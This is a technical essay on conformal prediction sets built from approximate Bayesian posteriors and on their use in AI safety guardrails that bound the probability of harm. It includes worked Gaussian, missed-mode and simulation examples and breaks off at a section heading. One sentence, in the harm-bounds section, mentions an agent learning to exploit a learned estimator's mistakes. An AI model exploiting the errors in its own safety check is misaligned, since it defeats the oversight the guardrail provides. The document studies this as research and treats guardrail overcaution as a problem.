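# Valid but uninformative conformal sets from poor posterior approximations

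## Conformal sets, approximate posteriors and guardrails

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers. The user picks an error rate, say 10 per cent, and the method returns sets that contain the true answer in at least 90 per cent of cases. This guarantee holds for every model, but the size of the sets depends heavily on the model. A poor model can produce vacuous sets, which meet the guarantee but rule out almost nothing.

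An uninformative conformal set can leave a safety mechanism with no action to permit. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study an experimental system that steers an airplane along the centre line of a taxiway using camera images. A neural network estimates the airplane's state, including its position, and a conformal step replaces that estimate with a set of states that contains the actual one with a chosen probability. A safety filter then allows an action (left, right or straight on) only if it is safe from every state in the set. Suppose the network is so poor that its sets, at 95 per cent coverage, include positions at both edges of the taxiway and headings that point off the pavement. Turning left is unsafe at the left edge, turning right is unsafe at the right edge, and going straight on is unsafe when the airplane points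 off the pavement, so the filter allows no action even though the 95 per cent figure is correct. Scarbro and colleagues call a state with no permitted action "stuck" and show that such states can occur even with perfect perception.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction, needs a trained base model, a calibration set and a conformity score. The calibration set consists of n examples with known answers that played no part in training. The conformity score s(x, y) is a number for how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x. A larger score means a worse fit, and for that reason many papers use the name "nonconformity score". For an image classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to label y. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free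 Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true answer.
2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂. Here α is the error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input x, keep every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. These candidates form the conformal set.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

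The guarantee assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when they all come independently from the same source. If there are no ties, the score of the new example's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among itself and the n calibration scores. The set contains the true answer when this score is among the k smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This happens with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α. Without ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so coverage is very close to 1 − α when the calibration set is large.

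This argument does not depend on the quality of the base model. The model enters only through the function s, and any function fixed before calibration turns exchangeable examples into exchangeable scores. A bad model gives high scores to true answers in both the calibration set and new cases, so the threshold rises to match. The guarantee can fail if the source of the data changes after calibration.

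*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) mentions the extreme case in which the score equals 1 for every input and every candidate. All calibration scores are then 1, so the threshold is 1, every candidate passes, and the set is the whole space of possible answers. Its coverage is 100 per cent, and a user who measured it would notice that it exceeds the target. If the score is random noise instead, measuring coverage would not reveal the problem. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that noise yields a random sample of the possible labels, just large enough to satisfy the guarantee. At 90 per cent coverage, the sample holds about nine in ten labels, whatever the input.

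Too little calibration data has a similar effect. When α is smaller than 1/(n+1), the required rank exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and every candidate passes. At 95 per cent coverage, the sets therefore cannot exclude anything unless there are at least 19 calibration examples. Adding examples fixes this problem but does not make an uninformative score more informative.

### Amortized posteriors and their errors

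The base model is often Bayesian. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior, the probability distribution over unknown quantities before seeing the data, by a likelihood, the probability of the data given each value of those quantities. Rescaling the product so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns given the data. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Simulation-Based Inference* with a thrown ball. The unknown θ is the angle of the throw and the observation x is the distance, with wind and measurement error as noise. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one but not an angle in between, so the posterior has two separate peaks, or modes.

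Exact posteriors usually cannot be computed. A standard technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws samples from the posterior, but it needs a new, long iterative computation for every observation. Patel and colleagues describe scientific applications with 10,000 observations or more. Amortized inference instead trains a neural network in advance and reuses it for every observation. Deistler and colleagues draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate one throw for each, and train a network on the angle-distance pairs to output a distribution over angles for any given distance. The trained network returns an approximate posterior q(θ | x) for 13, 15 or 16 metres in a single pass, without further simulation.

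*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), which analyses how such training converges, splits the gap between this amortized posterior and the true one, p(θ | x), into three parts. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the quantity that the training maximizes.) The variational family gap comes from the limited shapes that the network can output. For example, a single bell curve cannot match a posterior with two peaks, however long the training lasts. The amortization gap arises because one network serves all inputs and may be unable to produce the best available curve for each. The optimization gap is what remains when training stops short of the best network. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) traces some persistent errors to local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, which arise when the network summarizes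 the data and infers the posterior from that summary.

The training objective determines which kind of error a restricted family makes. Many objectives minimize a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio between two distributions that changes when the two swap places. Reverse KL takes the average over the approximation:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_{θ∼q} [log q(θ | x) − log p(θ | x)]

Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), penalizes q heavily for placing probability where the posterior has almost none, and hardly at all for missing a peak. A bell curve fitted to the 13-metre throw in this way covers either the low angles or the high ones. It is underdispersed (too narrow) and often gives the true value very little probability. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the true posterior instead, so it penalizes q for every plausible value that q neglects. The fitted curve then stretches across both peaks and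 puts much of its probability on intermediate angles, which the data exclude. Deistler and colleagues train with a loss that equals forward KL up to a constant. If the family is rich enough to contain the true posterior, both objectives have the same minimum.

Amortized inference need not be poor everywhere. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) examined networks that learn from synthetic datasets to output the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of the next outcome rather than of a parameter. They compared one network with a reference computed from 24 MCMC chains per task. The reference was only slightly better, and the gap depended mainly on how common datasets of that size had been in training. More synthetic data should shrink one component of the remaining error, and a larger network should shrink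 another, but they found no such assurance for the component that comes from the optimizer. Separately trained networks continued to disagree in rare settings even as the models grew. An amortized posterior may therefore be accurate on ordinary inputs but unreliable on unusual ones, which a safety mechanism also has to judge.

Conformal prediction applies directly to an amortized posterior. Patel and colleagues use the score s(x, θ) = 1/q(θ | x) and draw as many calibration pairs as they want from the simulator. The conformal set then contains all parameter values whose approximate density reaches a common threshold. In *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, Deliu and Liseo (2025) explain that the conformal step secures coverage even when the model or the prior is wrong, while the Bayesian part provides efficiency, meaning small sets at a given coverage. Angelopoulos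 and Bates state that, with a correct model and some technical assumptions, the posterior density gives the smallest average set of any conformal procedure with the same coverage. How much of this optimality an approximate posterior loses depends on the error, since a wrong density can still rank the candidates correctly.

### Harm bounds and guardrails

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check on each action an AI system is about to take. They start from a collection of theories, each a probabilistic model of how the world generates observations. One of the theories, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which. Harm is a binary event H whose probability depends on the theory and the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence.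 A majority vote could overrule the one member who is right about a danger. But as long as some member holds the true theory, the committee's highest estimate of the risk is never lower than the true risk.

The posterior over theories decides who has a seat. In the version for data that need not be independent, the procedure ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a fraction β of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If β is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the retained set T contains the true theory at every time step. The largest harm probability in the set is then a harm bound, an upper limit on the true risk in context x:

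P(H = 1 | x, τ*) ≤ max over τ in T of P(H = 1 | x, τ)

A guardrail is a procedure that blocks the action when this bound exceeds a set limit C.

The guardrail is somewhat overcautious even with an exact posterior. If 1,000 theories are equally probable at first and δ = 0.05, β must be below 0.00005. The set then keeps theories that the data barely support, and a single alarming one is enough to block an action. In a small test by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail with β close to zero rejected almost all actions.

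Realistic collections of theories are far too large for exact calculation, so the paper proposes amortized inference to make the posterior tractable. It also warns that approximating the retained set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Its open problems include overcaution (how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it) and approximation error (how to correct conservatively for a learned estimator's mistakes, including those the agent might learn to exploit). A conservative correction for approximation error makes overcaution worse, because it raises the harm bound and blocks more actions.

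In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. Their guardrail estimates how much releasing a prediction, rather than withholding it, would increase the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm). It withholds the prediction when the increase reaches a threshold, which the designers set conservatively to allow for estimation error. For decisions about probabilities, Bengio and colleagues add a safety margin proportional to the approximation error. Suppose that an action may go ahead only if the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent. If the estimator can be wrong by 2 percentage points, even an estimate of zero fails the test, so the guardrail blocks every action.

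Conformal calibration offers a way to measure the necessary margin on cases with known answers. Let C(x) be a conformal set for the unknown θ, where θ can stand for a theory, a parameter or a physical state. For a proposed action a, define

B(x, a) = max over θ in C(x) of P(H = 1 | x, a, θ)

Whenever the set contains the true θ, B is at least the true harm probability, so the bound holds in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. The taxiway filter works the same way, with the airplane's state as θ. Enlarging the set never lowers B. If the set is the whole space, an action passes only if no value of θ makes it too dangerous.

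### Marginal coverage, conditional coverage and efficiency

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90 per cent of the population and the other 10 per cent. Sets that always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one have 90 per cent marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require at least 90 per cent coverage at every input, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions about the data. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90 per cent target, the coverage of a particular calibrated system is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

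Even a perfect posterior does not guarantee conditional coverage when its density serves as the score. Patel and colleagues state that their sets attain conditional coverage if q equals the true posterior, but this is true only if the same density threshold gives the right coverage for every input. Suppose half of the inputs have a normal posterior with standard deviation 1 and the other half have one with standard deviation 2. A single threshold that gives 90 per cent coverage overall then gives about 94 per cent for the narrow posteriors and 86 per cent for the wide ones.

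Conformal sets can also achieve their target coverage but be so inefficient, or large, that they are of no use. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calls sets with valid coverage "reliable" and efficient ones "informative", and illustrates a reliable interval that is too wide to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the problem in sets built for the next token, or word fragment, in a text. The standard procedure adds tokens from the most probable downward until their total probability passes the calibrated threshold. Its sets contained the correct token 91.2 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent, but they held 847 tokens on average, with a median of 612.

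Vacuous sets also lower coverage among the non-vacuous sets. A set that contains every possible label cannot miss, so all the misses fall on the remaining sets, as *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) points out. If overall coverage is 90 per cent and half of the sets contain every label, coverage among the other half is 80 per cent. If four-fifths contain every label, coverage among the rest is 50 per cent. This matters for a guardrail that blocks every action when its set is vacuous, because the actions it allows all come from the remaining cases. A miss there need not cause harm, since the bound from a wrong set may still exceed the true risk, but the stated 90 per cent coverage does not apply to those cases.

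## Theory: which posterior errors make a valid set larger

Calibration adjusts a single number, the threshold. Raising it can bring the sets of a poor approximate posterior up to the target coverage, but it cannot change the order in which candidates enter those sets. How much a posterior error enlarges the sets therefore depends on how it changes that order. Some very large errors leave the sets as small as possible, while some modest ones double their length.

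### The smallest sets with a given coverage

Measuring the cost requires a benchmark, namely the smallest sets that someone with full knowledge of the true distribution could build. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, solve this problem for classification. Among all rules whose sets miss the true label with probability at most α, they look for the one that assigns the fewest labels on average. The best rule keeps every label whose true conditional probability reaches a common threshold t:

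H*(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t}

Here t is the value at which coverage equals exactly 1 − α. The result assumes such a value exists, but it may not exist when many pairs tie at the threshold.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Including label y in the set at input x adds p(x), the probability of x, to the average set size and p(x) · p(y | x) to coverage. The coverage gained per unit of size is therefore p(y | x), so including pairs (x, y) in descending order of p(y | x) reaches coverage 1 − α with the smallest average size. A rule that skips a pair with high p(y | x) has to make up the lost coverage with pairs that add less coverage for the same size.

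The argument also works for a continuous unknown, with length or volume in place of the number of labels. The ranking must come from the conditional density. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows why with two independent standard normal variables X and Y. If we rank pairs by their joint density p(x, y), the 90 per cent set is a disc of radius 2.15. The disc gives an interval for Y that covers 97 per cent of outcomes at x = 0 and 56 per cent at x = 2, and it gives no interval beyond x = 2.15. Since X carries no information about Y, the sensible interval is ±1.645 at every x, which is what ranking by p(y | x) produces.

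The score 1/q(θ | x) is constructed the same way, with the approximate posterior in place of the true one. If q is exact and the calibration set is large, the conformal sets match the benchmark. To predict an observable outcome rather than a parameter, Deliu and Liseo use the posterior predictive density as the score, and the same reasoning applies. *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* (2011) finds that, under regularity conditions, regions based on densities estimated from data approach the smallest possible size as the sample grows. The regions keep their coverage even without those conditions.

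Sets that minimise average size can still be unsuitable for a guardrail. Sadinle and colleagues point out that these optimal sets can be empty for some inputs, especially when the required coverage is low. A guardrail would need a separate rule for such inputs, because an empty set gives no harm bound. The optimal sets can also neglect rare cases. In one of their examples, 95 per cent of cases belong to one class and 5 per cent to another, and the input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for the common class and 1 for the rare one. At 96 per cent overall coverage, the optimal sets contain the true label in 99 per cent of common cases but only 32 per cent of rare ones. Finally, the set with the smallest volume need not give the lowest harm bound, because the bound depends on the most dangerous value in the set.

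### One threshold for every input

Lei and Wasserman show that when a user wants 90 per cent coverage at each input, rather than on average, the shortest sets keep the values with p(y | x) ≥ t(x), where the threshold t(x) may differ from input to input. For labels, *Set-valued classification* (2021) likewise finds the smallest set separately at each input when the error limit applies to each input. The solutions for per-input and average coverage agree only if the true density at the edge of the 90 per cent region is the same at every input.

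In the earlier example, where half of the posteriors have standard deviation 1 and half have standard deviation 2, a common density threshold gives intervals of length 3.77 and 5.89, an average of 4.83. Covering both groups at 90 per cent requires lengths of 3.29 and 6.58, an average of 4.93. The common threshold reduces the average length by 2 per cent because it moves coverage from the wide posteriors to the narrow ones, where the same coverage requires less length.

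Equal coverage increases set size this little only when the true posterior is known. Lei and Wasserman prove that a method that guarantees coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, must return sets of unbounded length around any input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For continuous inputs, this guarantee makes the sets uninformative however good the base model is.

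### A posterior with the wrong centre

Patel and colleagues analyse a case that is simple enough to solve completely. The unknown Θ and the observation X are both standard normal variables with correlation ρ, so the true posterior is N(ρx, 1 − ρ²). (N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.) The approximation q(θ | x) = N(tx, 1 − ρ²) has the correct variance but multiplies the observation by t instead of ρ. The conformal set follows in three steps:

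1. The score 1/q(θ | x) increases with the distance |θ − tx| and depends on nothing else. The set is therefore an interval tx ± r, with the same r for every input.
2. The interval contains the truth when |Θ − tX| ≤ r. The difference Θ − tX is normal with mean zero and variance κ = t² − 2tρ + 1.
3. With a large calibration set, coverage of 1 − α requires r = z√κ, where z is the matching normal quantile (1.645 for 90 per cent coverage).

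The conformal interval is thus tx ± z√κ. Rearranging κ separates the two sources of its length:

κ = (1 − ρ²) + (t − ρ)²

The term 1 − ρ² is the variance of the true posterior, which no method can remove. The term (t − ρ)² is the average squared distance between the approximate and true posterior means. The results for ρ = 0.9 and 90 per cent coverage are as follows.

| Slope t | κ | Width of conformal interval | Coverage of q's own 90% interval |
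|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (exact posterior) | 0.19 | 1.43 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 2.71 | 62% |
| 0 (data ignored) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 53% |
| −0.9 (wrong sign) | 3.43 | 6.09 | 30% |

After calibration, all five intervals have 90 per cent coverage. At t = 0 the interval is ±1.645 for every observation, which is what the prior alone would give. Approximations with a slope t between 0 and 1.8 give shorter intervals. Outside this range, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the user would get shorter intervals by discarding the observation.

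The bias also distorts conditional coverage. When t = 0, coverage is above 99.9 per cent at x = 0 but only 36 per cent at x = 2, where the true posterior is centred on 1.8, outside the interval. When t = 0.5, the figures are 97 and 65 per cent. Correcting the slope therefore makes the intervals shorter and coverage more even.

### Errors that calibration removes

Suppose the centre is right but the variance is wrong, so that q(θ | x) = N(ρx, s²) with an arbitrary s. The score still increases with |θ − ρx|, so the calibrated interval is still ρx ± z√(1 − ρ²). If s is one hundredth of the correct standard deviation, q's own 90 per cent interval contains the true θ only about 1 per cent of the time, but the calibrated interval has the optimal width of 1.43.

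The general reason is that calibration uses only the ranks of the scores. The threshold is the score of one particular calibration example. Replacing every score s(x, θ) by g(s(x, θ)), where g is any strictly increasing function, does not change which example that is or which candidates score below it, so the set stays the same. Calibration can thus undo any error that preserves the ranking of input and candidate pairs, but not an ordering error, which changes that ranking.

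The threshold is therefore a poor guide to set size. In the example with ρ = 0.9, the threshold on the 1/q scale is about 4.2 for the exact posterior and about 44 billion for the approximation with slope −0.9, but the approximation's interval is only 4.3 times as wide.

Standard measures of approximation quality can mislead in a similar way. A posterior with the right centre and one tenth of the correct standard deviation has a forward KL divergence of 47 nats (units of the natural logarithm) from the truth, yet its conformal sets are no larger than those from the true posterior. The posterior with slope 0 and the correct variance has a divergence of only 2.1 nats, but it more than doubles the length of the interval. A lower training loss does not necessarily mean smaller conformal sets, because much of the loss can come from errors that calibration removes.

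Extreme underdispersion can still cause numerical problems. If q is so narrow that its density rounds to zero at most true values, then the score 1/q is infinite at all of those values and their ranking is lost. Patel and colleagues obtained an infinite volume estimate for one approximation whose density at the threshold had rounded to zero. Using −log q as the score, and computing it without first evaluating q, preserves the ranking over a far wider range of densities.

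### Errors in comparing one input with another

An error in the variance is harmless in the Gaussian case because the true variance is the same at every input. When the true variance differs between inputs, the score must also rank candidates at one input against candidates at another. The example with standard deviations 1 and 2 shows how this ranking across inputs can fail. In each row below, q has the correct centre, so it ranks the candidates at any single input correctly.

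| Standard deviations in q (narrow, wide inputs) | Average length at 90% coverage | Coverage (narrow, wide inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (exact) | 4.83 | 94%, 86% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 4.93 | 90%, 90% |
| 1, 1 | 5.23 | 99%, 81% |
| 3, 6 | 6.32 | 100%, 80% |
| 2, 1 | 7.12 | 100%, 80% |

Exchanging the two standard deviations lengthens the sets by 47 per cent, because the approximation treats the easy inputs as hard and gives them unnecessarily long intervals.

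Making both of q's standard deviations ten times too small enlarges the sets by 2 per cent, whereas making both three times too large enlarges them by 31 per cent. The logarithm of a normal density contains a distance term, −θ²/2σ², and a spread term, −log σ. When q is far too narrow, the distance term dominates and the sets approach equal coverage. When q is far too wide, the spread term dominates, and almost every plausible value at a narrow input ranks above the values at a wide one. Of these two scale errors, underdispersion, the usual complaint about reverse KL, therefore enlarges the sets less once calibration has fixed the coverage.

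Separate thresholds can correct errors of this kind. If the user calibrates the narrow and wide inputs separately, all five approximations in the table produce the same intervals, with an average length of 4.93. On simulated benchmark problems, Patel and colleagues compared one threshold from 500,000 calibration pairs with five thresholds for separate regions of the input space, each from 100,000 pairs. The single threshold gave coverage above or below the target in individual regions, and the regional thresholds corrected this. Separate thresholds don't require a better posterior, but they do need enough calibration data in every region and groups that match the pattern of the error. They cannot help when q ranks the candidates wrongly at a single input.

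### A missed mode

Among the errors considered here, missing one of the posterior's two peaks enlarges the valid set the most. Let the true posterior be an equal mixture of N(5, 1) and N(−5, 1), and let the approximation q be N(5, 1), the kind of solution that minimising reverse KL tends to produce. The smallest 90 per cent set consists of an interval around each peak, with a total length of 6.6.

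The approximation ranks candidates by their distance from 5, so its conformal set is an interval centred on 5. The peak at 5 contributes 50 percentage points of coverage, and the set must include four-fifths of the peak at −5 to get the other 40. This requires a radius of 10.84, which gives an interval from −5.8 to 15.8, with a length of 21.7. The interval includes the gap between the peaks, where the truth almost never lies, and an equally long stretch on the far side of 5.

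Forward KL's error enlarges the set less here. It gives a broad normal distribution centred on 0, and the calibrated interval is ±6.3, with a length of 12.6. This is almost twice the optimum because the interval also covers the gap, but it avoids the useless stretch beyond the peak at 5.

How much a missed mode lengthens the set depends sharply on the coverage target. At 49 per cent coverage, the set built from N(5, 1) needs to cover only the near peak and has a length of 4.7. At 55 per cent it has to reach the other peak, and its length jumps to 17.4. In general, the set must span the gap once the probability in missed modes exceeds the permitted error rate α.

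Because all inputs share a threshold, errors at some inputs can cause this jump at all of them. Suppose that q is N(5, 1) at every input, which is exactly right at most inputs, but that the truth at the rest is the two-peaked mixture. If 10 per cent of inputs have two peaks, the missed peak accounts for 5 per cent of all cases, which falls within the permitted errors. The intervals then have length 3.9, against an optimal average of 3.6, but coverage at the two-peaked inputs is only 47 per cent. If 30 per cent of inputs have two peaks, the missed peak accounts for 15 per cent of cases. Every interval then has length 19.1, against an optimal average of 4.2, even at the 70 per cent of inputs where q is exact.

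*Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how missed modes affect conformal sets when the base model generates samples, as diffusion models and scientific simulators do. The underlying method draws K samples at each input, scores a candidate by its distance to the nearest sample, and returns a union of balls around the samples. When no sample falls in the mode that contains the true value, the true value's score is roughly the distance between modes. Frequent misses enlarge the sets across inputs, while rare misses leave coverage too low at particular inputs.

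Even with a perfect base model, all K draws can miss the mode containing the truth. If every input has two equally likely modes, this happens with probability 1/2^K, which is 12.5 per cent for three draws and 6.3 per cent for four. At 90 per cent coverage, the balls must therefore span the gap between the modes with three draws but not with four.

Zheng and Zhu propose drawing more samples at inputs with complex distributions and fewer at inputs with simple ones. They prove that, for the same total number of draws, this produces smaller sets than drawing the same number at every input, if the modes are compact and far apart. The advantage remains even if the fixed-number method uses the best possible radius at each input, because no radius can make up for a missing mode. In their illustration, moving three draws from a simple input to a two-peaked one reduces the average set size from 6.69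 to 6.24.

### A formula for expected set size

Worked examples with known posteriors cannot cover every base model. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derive a formula that holds for any score function and any number n of calibration examples:

E[size of C(X)] = ∫ P(τ ≥ r) · m(r) dr

Here τ is the calibrated threshold, so P(τ ≥ r) is the probability that candidates with score r are included in the set. The factor m(r) is the amount of the answer space that has score r, averaged over inputs. A base model can therefore enlarge the sets by giving high scores to true answers, which raises the threshold, or by giving low scores to many false answers, which lets more of them in at a given threshold.

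The basic formula requires the calibration scores to be independent of the scores at the new input. If the calibration scores are also independent draws from one distribution, P(τ ≥ r) is a binomial probability, the chance that fewer than ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the n scores lie below r. These conditions are stronger than exchangeability, which is all the coverage guarantee needs, but they do not require the model to be good.

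For a score equal to the distance between a candidate and a predicted value, m(r) is always 2, since one candidate lies at distance r on each side, so the expected set size depends only on the distribution of errors. Dhillon and colleagues show that if one model's errors are larger than another's at every quantile, its expected set is at least as large. In the Gaussian example, the errors |Θ − tX| grow in proportion to √κ, so the ranking of the five slopes holds for every calibration size and every α. When two scores have different factors m(r), comparing their error distributions does not determine which gives smaller sets. For example, multiplying every score by ten raises the scores but leaves the sets unchanged, because fewer candidates lie at each value.

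Dhillon and colleagues also tested several scores with random forests. One was the crude 0–1 score, which is 0 for the label the classifier predicts and 1 for every other label. Because this score ignores how the classifier ranks the other labels, a set holds either one label or all of them. It holds all of them whenever the classifier errs too often on the calibration data. On the Landsat dataset, which has six classes, the 0–1 score gave an average of 4.79 labels at 90 per cent coverage, while one minus the predicted probability gave 1.02. The choice of score can therefore make a set vacuous even when the classifier has learned enough to give an informative one.

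### What information theory adds

Some uncertainty remains even with a perfect posterior, and Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, relate it to set size. They measure it by the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the average uncertainty about the answer that is left after seeing the input. For M possible labels, one of their inequalities gives

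average of log₂ |C(X)| ≥ H(Y | X) − h(α) − α log₂ M

where h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α (0.47 bits at α = 0.1) and empty sets count as zero in the average. The result assumes a finite number of labels, an error rate below one half and, for some versions, scores without ties.

With 1,024 labels, 90 per cent coverage and a conditional entropy of 8 bits, the right-hand side is 6.5 bits. The geometric mean of the set sizes is then at least 92 labels, whatever the base model. The bound can be far below the achievable size. If the input carries no information about the label and all 1,024 labels are equally likely, the bound is 370 labels, but 90 per cent coverage requires 922 on average. With a conditional entropy of 1 bit, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound rules out no set size.

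A second version of the bound applies when the sets depend on the input only through the model's output Ŷ. In that case, H(Y | Ŷ) can replace H(Y | X). A model that discards relevant information has a higher H(Y | Ŷ) and therefore a higher floor on set size. Reversibly rescaling the output leaves the floor unchanged because it discards no information.

The floor does not, however, account for every ordering error. In the Gaussian example, the posterior with slope −0.9 has lost no information, because its mean determines x. Its interval is still more than four times the optimal width, since the score uses that information wrongly. A developer could repair this error by learning a correction to the output, without repeating the inference. With slope 0, the output is the same for every observation, so no later correction to it can recover the lost information.

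Correia and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the forward KL divergence between the truth and the model, averaged over inputs. The bound is the divergence between the actual coverage of the sets and the probability that the model assigns to them. With slope 0, the actual coverage is 90 per cent, but q assigns its conformal sets a probability of 99.98 per cent. This gap proves that q is wrong, but not that the sets are too large, because a harmless error in a constant variance produces the same kind of gap.

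### Causes of large sets other than posterior error

A conformal set can be large even when the posterior is exact, so its size alone is not enough to conclude that the posterior is poor. If the correlation ρ in the Gaussian example is 0.3 instead of 0.9, the exact posterior gives an interval of width 3.14, only slightly narrower than the 3.29 obtained by ignoring the data. This interval is wider than the one the badly biased slope of 0.2 gives when ρ = 0.9. Only a comparison with the best achievable set for the same problem isolates the effect of the approximation. Language-model filters need the same comparison, because part of their abstention rate is unavoidable.

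Too few calibration examples also make every set vacuous, whatever the posterior. The minimum number needed to avoid this, 1/α − 1, is 9 for 90 per cent coverage, 99 for 99 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent. A harm bound that must hold with very high probability therefore needs many cases with known answers before its set can exclude anything.

The penalty falls quickly as the number of calibration examples rises above the minimum. With the exact posterior and ρ = 0.9, the average width at 90 per cent coverage is 1.60 with 9 calibration examples, 1.45 with 99 and 1.43 in the limit. The penalty multiplies the width by the same factor for every slope t, so with 9 examples the sets are 12 per cent wider than in the limit whether the posterior is good or bad. More calibration data can remove this extra width, and in simulation-based inference the simulator can generate that data.

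Imprecise answers in the calibration data also limit how small valid sets can be. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) considers examples that come with a set of possible answers instead of the true one. Any value in that set could be the truth, so a method that guarantees coverage for every distribution consistent with the data has to allow for all of them. If each answer set contains at least L labels, or is an interval of length L, the average size of the prediction sets must be at least L(1 − α). In the Gaussian example, if the calibration data locate θ only within intervals of length 3, sets with 90 per cent coverage must have an average length of at least 2.7, almost twice the 1.43 that the exact posterior achieves with precise answers. The paper responds by weakening the guarantee, so that the sets need only contain some value compatible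 with the imprecise answer. This permits smaller sets but no longer ensures coverage of the true value.

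## Simulation studies: set size when the true parameters are known

In a simulation, we know the true parameter that generated each observation, and calibration data are usually unlimited. This rules out imprecise parameter values and too few calibration examples as causes of large sets. The uncertainty that remains under the exact posterior is a property of the simulator, so it is the same for every approximation. If two approximate posteriors for the same simulator give sets with equal coverage but different sizes, the difference comes from the approximations, apart from sampling error.

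Calibration takes very little time in this setting. For each of their benchmark tasks, Patel and colleagues spent between ten minutes and two hours training a network and less than a second calibrating it. Simulations can measure how much of a posterior's error remains after calibration in the form of larger sets.

### Three training objectives on one time series

One of Patel and colleagues' tests uses an ARCH model, a time-series model in which a large shock makes the next step noisier:

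y_m = θ₁ y_{m−1} + e_m, with e_m = ξ_m √(0.2 + θ₂ e²_{m−1})

Here ξ_m is standard normal noise, θ₁ controls how much of each value carries over to the next, and θ₂ controls how strongly a shock raises the noise. The task is to infer both parameters from a series of 100 steps. The prior is uniform over a rectangle with an area of 2, with θ₁ between −1 and 1 and θ₂ between 0 and 1.

Patel and colleagues trained the same type of network with three objectives. Maximizing the ELBO amounts to minimizing reverse KL. The importance-weighted bound (IWBO) is a tighter version of the ELBO that weights several draws from the approximation, here ten. Forward-amortized variational inference (FAVI) minimizes forward KL on simulated pairs. The results at 95 per cent nominal coverage were as follows.

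| | ELBO | IWBO | FAVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage before calibration | 4% | 41% | 93% |
| Coverage after calibration | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mean area of the conformal set | 1.32 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| Standard error of the area | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Share of the prior rectangle | 66% | 71% | 37% |

A set built without using the data would need an area of 1.90 for the same coverage. The ELBO and IWBO sets are smaller, so they are somewhat informative, but they rule out only about a third of the parameter space, whereas FAVI's sets rule out almost two-thirds.

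The size of the exact posterior's sets is unknown here, so the full increase in set size due to each approximation is also unknown. But the smallest possible sets are, on average, no larger than FAVI's. If the measured areas are accurate, the ELBO sets are therefore at least 77 per cent larger than necessary and the IWBO sets at least 91 per cent larger.

Coverage before calibration was a poor guide to these sizes. The ELBO posterior was far worse calibrated than the IWBO posterior, yet the areas of their calibrated sets differ by less than half the standard error of the ELBO figure. For example, suppose the true posterior over two parameters is normal, and an approximation has the right centre and shape but is so narrow that its 95 per cent regions cover the truth 41 per cent of the time. Making it a further 3.6 times narrower in each direction lowers that coverage to 4 per cent. If the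 true posterior has the same spread at every input, calibration gives identical sets in both cases.

Calibration can also make regions smaller. FAVI's nominal 50 per cent regions covered the truth 55 per cent of the time, so at that level the approximation was slightly too wide. In two examples from Patel and colleagues, calibration shrinks FAVI's region for one observation and enlarges it for the other.

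### Eleven parameters of a galaxy

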